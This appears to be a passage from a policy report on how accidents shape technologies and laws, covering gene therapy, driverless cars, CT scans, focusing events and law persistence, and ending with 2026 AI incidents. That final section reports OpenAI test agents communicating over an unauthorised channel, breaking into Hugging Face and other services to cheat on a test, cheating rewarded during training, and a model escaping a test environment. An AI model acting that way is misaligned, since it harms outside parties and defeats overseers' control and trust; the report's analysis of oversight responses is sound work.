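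A single death did more visible damage to gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. The first approved trial began in 1990, but hundreds of trials had produced very little, and a 1995 review for the US National Institutes of Health warned that scientists were overselling the field. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disease, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later from a severe immune reaction.

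The FDA halted the institute's human trials, and funding and interest in the field fell. The field had another setback from 2002, when several children in a French trial developed leukaemia. Ten years after Gelsinger's death, neither the United States nor the European Union had approved a gene therapy. The EU approved its first in 2012 and the United States in 2017. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because the early treatments hardly worked.

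The death also seems to have changed the field's technical direction. James Wilson, who ran the institute, turned to a different family of viruses that provoke a weaker immune reaction. His laboratory discovered the virus in that family that now delivers Zolgensma, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease that kills many infants. Gene therapy recovered about 13 to 18 years after the death, using different tools.

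### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest comparison for AI, because an AI system makes the decisions that can kill people. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

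Arizona barred Uber from testing in the state, and the company stopped its tests everywhere for nine months. Uber sold its driverless car unit in December 2020. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had been testing cars with nobody behind the wheel in the same metropolitan area since late 2017. Less than nine months after the crash, Waymo launched a paid service there, at first mostly with human operators on board. The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require every company testing driverless cars to submit a safety assessment. In 2021 the regulator ordered companies to report their crashes, a much lighter requirement.

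The second major accident involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open with the regulator about the dragging. Cruise halted its service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

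Developers have also given up on driverless cars without having a serious accident. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, closed in 2022 because its owners no longer expected a profit soon enough. General Motors also cited business reasons for abandoning Cruise's taxis, namely the cost of expanding and growing competition. Cruise might therefore have closed eventually anyway, but the accident took its cars off the road just as it was trying to expand.

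Waymo has grown very fast since then, with paid rides doubling about every seven months, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in late March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). It had around 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It also has many competitors, including Baidu's Apollo Go, which by its own count was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week in China by late 2025. Uber has returned to the business as a partner, offering Waymo rides through its app in some cities (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*).

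Waymo's ridership in California recovered quickly from a dip in summer 2026. The company took its cars off freeways in May because they handled roadworks badly, and began sending them back at the end of July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that weekly rides in the state averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 13% below April's peak. In September they reached a record 357,000. The freeway pause is a plausible but unproven cause of the dip.

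Waymo's cars soon had trouble with roadworks again. They entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, without hurting anyone, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It can return to California's freeways only after showing that its cars can deal safely with roadworks and emergency vehicles, according to *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026). Its taxis still run on ordinary streets. Regulators can restrict an AI system in the same way, by withdrawing one dangerous ability while people keep using the rest, which makes a complete ban less likely.

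Nobody knows how many driverless cars there would be if the Uber and Cruise accidents had never happened. The accidents may have made cities and passengers more cautious, which would have slowed Waymo too. But Cruise's departure left Waymo with one fewer rival, and it may have prevented a worse accident that would have damaged the whole industry. The rapid growth shows only that any slowdown did not stop the technology.

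Each accident also harmed only one person, so neither was close to a mid-sized disaster. A fault in software that thousands of cars share could do much more damage. Both of Waymo's November recalls seem to have covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. A fault that killed 50 people in one morning could put all of those cars out of service, and no American competitor could quickly replace them, whereas Waymo was ready to take Cruise's place when Cruise left.

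Whether a company survives an accident also depends on its funding. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo can afford an expensive mistake as long as Alphabet and other investors keep paying, whereas General Motors was less willing to keep funding Cruise.

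### What companies invent after an accident

Case histories can't easily show whether an accident changed the direction of research, because nobody knows what engineers would have worked on otherwise. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measures an accident's effect on research into CT scanners, which combine many X-rays into a detailed image. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that a misconfigured scanner had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

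Galasso and Luo compared eight categories of patents on radiation safety with 132 other categories for the same types of machine, from 2005 to 2015. In simplified form, they estimated

effect = change in safety patents after 2010 − change in other patents after 2010

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all these machines equally, such as a boom in medical imaging. Each safety category gained 1.78 patents a year on top of the 1.63 it would probably have had without the scare, an increase of about 110%. The true effect may be smaller, because companies could have moved engineers from other features to safety, which would have reduced patents in the comparison group. Galasso and Luo found increases of 56% to 87% when they used other medical devices for comparison. The increase was 36% in the strictest version, which left out companies that patented in both fields.

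This change of direction didn't reduce the overall pace of innovation. Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices rose by about 30% compared with other devices. Doctors ordered far fewer high-radiation scans, but hospitals replaced their scanners sooner. A bill in Congress on the training of scanner operators had 134 co-sponsors but never passed. Demand from worried customers, with some pressure from the FDA, seems to have been enough to change the direction of innovation without that law. The increase in safety patents was still growing several years after the scare, but the patent data end in 2015, so the study can't show whether it lasted.

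Some of the inventions were simple, such as alerts that warn of a high dose. Others revived a method of constructing images that the industry had set aside decades earlier because it was slower and produced worse pictures. The method needed much less radiation, and after the scare customers were willing to accept its drawbacks. If a disaster made customers value safety more, AI developers might likewise return to tools that wait for human approval, even though they are slower than autonomous agents.

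In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, a scare is likely to increase innovation overall if existing products are much less safe than science allows, and to reduce it if they are already close to that limit. After the hospital attack, developers might quickly find better ways to detect criminal users. If they could not, the attack might mainly lead investors to avoid the riskiest products.

Other studies have found mixed effects on innovation. Galasso and Luo cite one in which recalls of medical devices reduced innovation at the company responsible and increased it at its rivals, and another in which withdrawals of drugs had the opposite effects. In earlier work, they found that when companies selling polymers to makers of medical implants faced a greater risk of lawsuits, the suppliers restricted sales and innovation in implants fell sharply. AI developers also depend on a few suppliers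 of chips and cloud computing. If courts held a cloud company partly liable for the hospital attack, it might refuse to serve smaller developers, which could slow them down even if no law restricted AI.

### Comparing the cases

| Accident | Speed | Technical direction | Rules | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | Ended a declining service about two years early | Shift to aeroplanes already under way | Little lasting effect | German airship operator closed |
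| Comet, 1954 | Little lasting effect on jet travel | Stronger cabins | Stricter tests for metal fatigue | Lead passed from Britain to the United States, perhaps inevitably |
| Thalidomide, 1957–1961 | Possibly fewer new drugs | More clinical testing | Major law, still in force | No clear change |
| Gelsinger, 1999 | Slowed for about a decade | Different viruses | Closer oversight of trials | Leading institute lost its human trials |
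| CT overdoses, 2009 | More new products | Strong shift towards lower doses | Proposed law failed | Largest firms increased their share of innovations |
| Uber, 2018, and Cruise, 2023 | No lasting slowdown visible | No clear change | Crash reporting; suspended permits | Both left; Waymo leads in the United States |

Accidents seem to do the most damage to technologies that people can easily do without. Passengers could take aeroplanes instead of airships, and patients did not yet depend on gene therapy because it hardly worked. Doctors still needed CT scans, so manufacturers had good reason to make them safer. Many businesses already depend on AI, which suggests that a disaster would slow its development less than Gelsinger's death slowed gene therapy. Uses of AI that are still experimental would be more vulnerable.

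The number of developers affects who gains from an accident. Boeing was ready to overtake de Havilland, and Waymo was ready to replace Cruise, so customers could change supplier without giving up the technology, as the replacement argument implies.

An accident's effect also depends on whether people blame one company or the whole technology. Regulators blamed the Cruise accident mainly on Cruise, partly because of how the company behaved afterwards, and they let Waymo continue. Gelsinger's death raised doubts about gene therapy as a whole. After the hospital attack, a company that had ignored warnings about the gang might lose its business to competitors. If investigators found that any leading model could have done the same, governments would have more reason to restrict them all.

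The number of deaths in an accident explains little about how much it slows a technology. Jesse Gelsinger's death slowed gene therapy more than the 56 deaths in the 1954 Comet crashes slowed jet travel. But thalidomide harmed the most people and led to the most durable law, so the scale of harm may affect regulation more than the pace of development.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Four factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only six rows. Each case also has a plausible rival explanation, such as the helium shortage or Boeing's larger aircraft. The driverless car accidents are too recent to know their effects after ten years. The cases are also all fairly famous, and accidents often become famous because something changed afterwards. A fairer test would first list every accident above a certain size in several industries, including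 hundreds of airliner crashes that most people have forgotten, and only then look at what followed.

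## Whether disasters change laws and whether those laws last

Thalidomide and Three Mile Island both led to stricter rules, but governments respond to many other disasters with only a debate and some money for repairs. For the hospital attack to affect AI law decades later, legislators would have to pass a law they would not otherwise have passed, and that law would have to survive. Large studies suggest that disasters lead to new laws less reliably than the famous cases imply, but that laws tend to last a long time once they pass.

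### How a disaster gets a government's attention

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that puts a problem on the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper he co-wrote, gives his definition of a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or shows that harm could follow. The harm falls mainly on a particular area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time.

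The hospital attack would meet all these conditions. The intensive-care deaths that Holly Elmore imagines would not, because the news would come out one hospital at a time. Nor would a slow build-up of AI-run frauds. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 fits the definition poorly, because it developed over weeks and experts had expected a pandemic. It dominated the news and the business of Congress, but by early 2021 governments had learned little from it that they could apply to similar dangers.

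Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much influence one will have. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues review, a single event tends not to be enough to bring change, which is more likely once a government has experienced the same problem several times. The hospital attack might therefore change little by itself but make a law more likely after a second attack.

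Attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs divided the process into five stages, which Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list as follows:

1. the problem exists but the public has not noticed it;
2. people discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it;
3. they realise what a solution would cost;
4. they gradually lose interest;
5. the problem enters a "post-problem" stage, in which it gets little attention.

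If a government sets up an agency during the second stage, the agency may still be there in the fifth. To see how often this happens, Peters and Hogwood examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In most policy areas, this activity clearly peaked in one decade. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. That figure is somewhat too high, because the last "decade" in their data lasts twelve and a half years. Many of the peaks also came from wars and economic crises, so the study is only indirect evidence about accidents. But it suggests that governments seldom go back to ignoring a problem once they have organisations to deal with it.

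Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy often stays the same for decades and then changes abruptly. In the stable periods, pressure in one direction produces pressure in the other, as a thermostat responds to cold by turning up the heat. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* calls this negative feedback. A small group often controls both how people understand an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this arrangement using Baumgartner and Jones's term, "policy monopoly". When the monopoly breaks down, positive feedback can take over. Politicians talk about the issue because voters care about it, which makes voters care more.

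A few technical officials and company lawyers might handle AI rules until the hospital attack, after which the rules might suddenly concern health ministers, unions and the courts too. On this theory, most disasters change almost nothing and a few change a great deal. The average effect across many disasters would then describe any one of them poorly, but it would still be the right starting point for someone who could not tell which kind was coming.

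### What happens after disasters in general

The largest test of whether disasters lead to better policy found no sign that they do. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries that had reported to the United Nations on their progress in reducing disaster risk. Each country rated itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as setting up early-warning systems. The study tested whether floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards in 2007–2011 were associated with changes in these scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. It measured each country's disasters against its own history, since a flood that is routine in Bangladesh would be a shock in Finland.

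Countries with unusually frequent or deadly disasters improved their policies no more than other countries did. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. About three-quarters of all the countries reported some improvement, so anyone who looked only at countries hit by a disaster would have seen most of them improve their policies afterwards and might easily have credited the disaster.

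Individual countries varied widely. Chile's economic losses from disasters were 5.5 times their long-term average, and it reported one of the largest improvements. Japan's losses, including those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times their long-term average, but it reported no change. Japan did replace its nuclear regulator in 2012 because of the Fukushima accident, so the UN scores evidently miss some important reforms. Governments also assign the scores themselves, and the scores cover only a few years. The study is good evidence that disasters do not generally lead to broad policy improvements, but it is weaker evidence about specific laws.

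*The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that shootings affected American state gun laws, though often not in the direction that gun control campaigners wanted. It compared states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. A shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state's legislature over the following year. The number of new laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in legislatures that Republicans controlled, but shootings had no significant effect on the laws passed in legislatures that Democrats controlled.

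Both parties could see the same deaths as support for what they already believed. Supporters of gun control concluded that fewer people should have guns, and opponents concluded that more people needed guns to defend themselves. The hospital attack could produce a similar split. In response, one government might require a licence for powerful AI models, while another might relax its rules so that hospitals could buy AI defences sooner. A count of new AI laws would not show that the two governments had moved in opposite directions.

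Gun policy divided Americans long before any of these shootings. DeLeo and colleagues note that on highly contested issues, each side tries to fill the debate with its own account of the problem, so school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law. If AI becomes as partisan as guns, a disaster will be less likely to lead to restrictions. People who want restrictions therefore have a reason to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue before a disaster happens.

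### Who has a proposal ready

Lawmakers rarely have time to design a good law from scratch after a disaster. The political scientist John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", described policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts and campaigners have developed, and politics, including the public mood and the party in power. A law becomes possible when the three come together. According to DeLeo and colleagues, this usually has to happen while the public and media are still paying attention to the disaster and recovery.

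Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The spill created public demand for a law, but the arguments over who should pay for a clean-up and how to build safer tankers were already familiar. Senator Kefauver likewise had a drug bill under way before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

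Organised supporters matter, as does a written proposal. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that American gun-control campaigners had become better organised. He expected well-informed advocates to promote specific policies whenever the issue was in the news, which earlier campaigns could not do. If he is right, future shootings may change laws more than past ones did. The same could be true of AI, where several groups have begun to draft proposals for use after an incident.

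Birkland (2018) describes how an event gives advocates more effective arguments for changes they already want, but he is cautious about whether it helps governments find policies that address the real problem. After the hospital attack, the people with a bill ready might be campaigners for a pause in AI development or police forces that want access to private messages. The better-prepared group might succeed even if its bill would have done nothing to prevent the attack.

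Passing a law also doesn't prove that a government has learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes, with no review of whether those programmes work. Such a law could be popular, pass quickly and last for decades without making a second attack on the hospitals any less likely.

### How long laws last

Researchers had little systematic evidence on whether laws last until the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had voted on in close referendums since 1900. A count of old laws still in force would not have shown how many of them would have passed later anyway. His abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

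Close votes offer a way to find out. A proposal that wins 50.4% of the vote and one that wins 49.6% probably had much the same support, and slightly different weather on polling day could have reversed either result. If a large group of narrow winners and a large group of narrow losers are alike in other respects, any later difference between them comes from the vote itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Freitas-Groff used referendums within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold and, in simplified form, calculated

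effect of passing = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, as were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, which had passed at a later attempt. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 100 years later by about 40 percentage points. The effect was more than 40 points after 20 and 40 years. Freitas-Groff puts the effect's half-life at about 50 years, but the fading-gap formula fits these results badly because much of the decline comes in the first few decades and the effect then hardly shrinks.

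The early decline happens largely because supporters of a failed proposal try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that this was common with local referendums on preserving open land, many of which narrowly failed and later passed. Failed bills in Congress often return in a weaker form, according to Freitas-Groff. California's governor similarly vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a weaker one, SB 53, the following year. If a disaster in 2024 had saved SB 1047, California's law would have been stricter, but the state would probably have ended up with an AI safety law either way.

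Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of Congressional legislation and foreign referendums. It held across subjects and for both important and trivial policies. He found no evidence that people came to like a policy after living with it. His explanation is that most people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over. A law can then stay in force for decades because nobody cares enough to repeal it, even if most voters would no longer choose it.

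### Why prominent issues may be different

Policies persisted somewhat less when they had received more news coverage before the election campaign or directly affected more people. When many people care about an issue, opponents of a successful proposal keep trying to repeal it and supporters of a failed one keep bringing it back, so the original vote matters less. This matters here because a law passed after a disaster almost always concerns a prominent issue.

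However, a disaster may make an issue prominent only briefly. Few Americans thought about the design of oil tankers before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The Oil Pollution Act then required new tankers to have double hulls and gave owners until 2015 to retire the last single-hulled ones, by which time most voters had long forgotten the subject. A law on an issue like this should be very durable, because it passes while the public is paying attention and few people have a reason to attack it afterwards.

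AI is unlikely to be as obscure as tanker design, because it affects far more people. The bills and lawsuits of 2026 show that it was already a political issue without a disaster on the scale of the hospital attack. Companies restricted by a licensing law would also have a lot of money to spend on weakening it. Narrow technical rules, such as those on how hospitals isolate their backup systems, might last longer than a licence for the most capable models, because hardly anyone would campaign against them.

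Votes that follow a disaster can also be lopsided, unlike close referendums. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the US Senate passed the Patriot Act, a security law, by 98 votes to 1. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that for policies with more than 55% support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually even if they fail at first. But a bill that is popular only because of a recent disaster may not get a second chance once the public mood changes, so the vote could matter more than his simulation implies.

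### Putting the two probabilities together

To estimate the effect of the hospital attack on the law at some later date, one has to allow at both steps for what would have happened anyway:

effect of the attack = (p₁ − p₀) × (s₁ − s₀)

Here p₁ is the chance that a licensing law passes within two years of the attack, and p₀ is the chance that it would have passed in those two years without the attack. If the law passes in that period, s₁ is the chance that it is in force at the later date. If it does not, s₀ is the chance that a similar law passes afterward and is in force at the later date.

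Suppose, for illustration, that the attack raises the chance of a licensing law from 20% to 50%. The figures in the table are also illustrative, although the last row resembles the long-run results for close referendums.

| Years after the two-year period | In force if the law passed (s₁) | In force if it did not (s₀) | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 15% | 24 percentage points |
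| 10 | 85% | 35% | 15 percentage points |
| 30 | 80% | 40% | 12 percentage points |

In this example, the attack raises the chance of having such a law from 45% to 60%, or by 15 points. Multiplying the 50% chance of a law by its 85% chance of surviving ten years gives 42.5%, but that overstates the attack's effect because it ignores the chance that such a law would have existed anyway.

The attack's effect on whether a law passes is more uncertain than how long the law would last. If the attack raised the chance of a law by only 5 points, its effect after ten years would be only 2.5 points. The calculation also rests on the untested assumption that a law passed after a disaster lasts as long as the same law passed in calmer times.

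### When a law stays but the technology moves on

A law can stay in force long after it has stopped having much effect. Tankers change slowly, so a rule about their hulls is still useful decades later, but AI changes so fast that a law may soon describe systems that nobody builds any more. Economists and lawyers call this gap between new technology and slower-moving rules the "pacing problem". *The Rigidity Cycle and the Pacing Problem* (Kiesling, 2025) connects it with another of Anthony Downs's ideas, that government bureaucracies become more rigid as they grow.

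California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which could soon miss some dangerous models. MIRI's rough forecast is that the computing needed to match a given model will fall 20-fold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold a year later with 5 × 10^24 operations. The law would still cover the leading companies, whose newest models use more computing power, but a gang could use a model that matches slightly older ones, from a developer the law did not reach. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

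When the public loses interest in a law, legislators are less likely to repeal it, but they are also less likely to update it. This makes Freitas-Groff's results less encouraging for AI safety, because he measured whether a policy was in force, not how well it worked.

An old law might even make it harder to pass a better one. Suppose that ten years after the attack, 40% of the laws passed soon after it still restrict the leading AI systems, compared with 70% of the laws passed later with newer systems in mind. In the illustrative example, the attack then raises the chance of an effective law after ten years by about 3 percentage points instead of 15. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a regulator change the technical details, though the regulator may then relax them.

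A law also loses its effect if officials do not enforce it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 American cities and towns have adopted resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun laws. Sweden kept most of its nuclear reactors running after the date it had planned to close them all. If AI inspectors lose their budget, developers may have to do little more than file a form to comply with a licensing law.

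### Powers and secrecy

Governments also respond to disasters by giving themselves more power. The Patriot Act made it easier for American investigators to obtain private records, a change officials had wanted before the attacks of 11 September. Congress was wary of making such powers permanent in a hurry, so it set several of them to expire at the end of 2005. It then repeatedly extended the power over business records before letting it lapse in 2020.

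Broad powers may stay useful for longer than technical rules. A week after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible, and later presidents relied on the same authorisation to fight groups that did not exist in 2001. A safety rule for one type of AI model could be useless within three years, but a law that let a government inspect any computer system "to prevent AI attacks" would still apply to later systems. The most lasting effect of a disaster on governance could therefore be surveillance that supporters had presented as temporary.

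Secrecy can make these powers harder to correct. For years, the US government used the business-records power to collect millions of Americans' phone records, with the approval of a court that met in secret. Most of the public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked classified documents, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. After the hospital attack, a government would have good reason to keep the gang's methods secret, since others could copy them. But if it also hid how the AI system had helped, other developers might repeat the same mistake, and voters could not judge whether the new powers had anything to do with the attack.

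## What AI incidents have changed so far

No AI incident up to early December 2026 came close to the scale of the hospital attack. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and this incident drew the strongest response. OpenAI changed how it trains and monitors its models within weeks. Congress held a hearing and received several bills but passed none. There is no clear sign that AI progress slowed.

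### A break-in during a test

OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards on several models to test how well they could exploit software flaws. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

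The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they obtained limited private data and some login credentials from Hugging Face, but did not affect OpenAI's customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services. A week after OpenAI admitted its role, Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) called the reported loss of data "fairly benign", since the agents had taken answers to a test. The damage was far below the mid-sized range.

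*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because the risk of harm fell below both laws' thresholds. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the law. Europe's rules are broader. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable there, though future ones may not be.

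### The response from July to December

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then paused all reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning, and to all tests with tools, for models at or above a certain level of ability. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. Those measures were in force by August, but a system that would shut down dangerous activity without human help was still a goal.

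Legislators moved almost as fast. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Under the bill, as described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company that defied the order up to $20 million a day. At the end of November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

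As introduced, the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and the model mainly responsible had not been released.

By mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing to introduce an AI kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a bipartisan safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected all three to stall, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner.

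On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the same day that he would never stifle AI's growth.

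Trump's AI task force set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). None of these dates has arrived yet.

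The day after the accord, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents. Hawley, who chaired it, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged Congress to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Two other senators, one from each party, worried that restrictions would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that they would, asking why China's government, which had "severely restricted the internet", would let AI agents operate unchecked.

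The courts may decide some of this before Congress does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the break-in. It asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, but sought no damages. OpenAI said the case had no merit. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to stop OpenAI and four competitors from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

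Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most ambitious proposal on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that they would measure ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

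Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies to use more reinforcement learning. This is a concern because OpenAI's investigation found that cheating had become more common during a reinforcement learning run, which had then rewarded it.

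| Response | Position in early December 2026 | How far the incident explains it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Two-week pause over; largest run still on hold in late August | Largely, together with worries about a new model |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | In force | Largely |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Prompted its introduction |
| White House accord | Signed but not binding; first deadline 31 December | One reason among several |
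| Lawsuits | Before the courts | Central to two of the three |
| Agreed limits on ability | A proposal, with a partly critical reply | Unclear |

### What was already under way

Washington had begun to restrict advanced AI before the break-in. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) recounts that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft. In its original form, it would have stopped states from adding certain obligations for AI developers, which could have weakened governance in some states. A November outline would let states keep stricter laws, but its sponsors have not yet published new text.

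OpenAI also had a reason to slow down besides the break-in. In early August it found that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and it delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had nothing to do with the break-in, so OpenAI would probably have tightened security around the model anyway. The monitoring of weaker models is easier to credit to the incident, because no model before Astra had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

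Without the incident, safety commitments might have continued to loosen. In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. By August, the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing", and Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing some releases. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that "neither is stopping".

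The Hugging Face incident was one of many. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude, and by the new year people had nearly forgotten it, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos escaped from a closed test environment, which also drew little public reaction. More cases came to light after July, including attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of experiments that had gone wrong.

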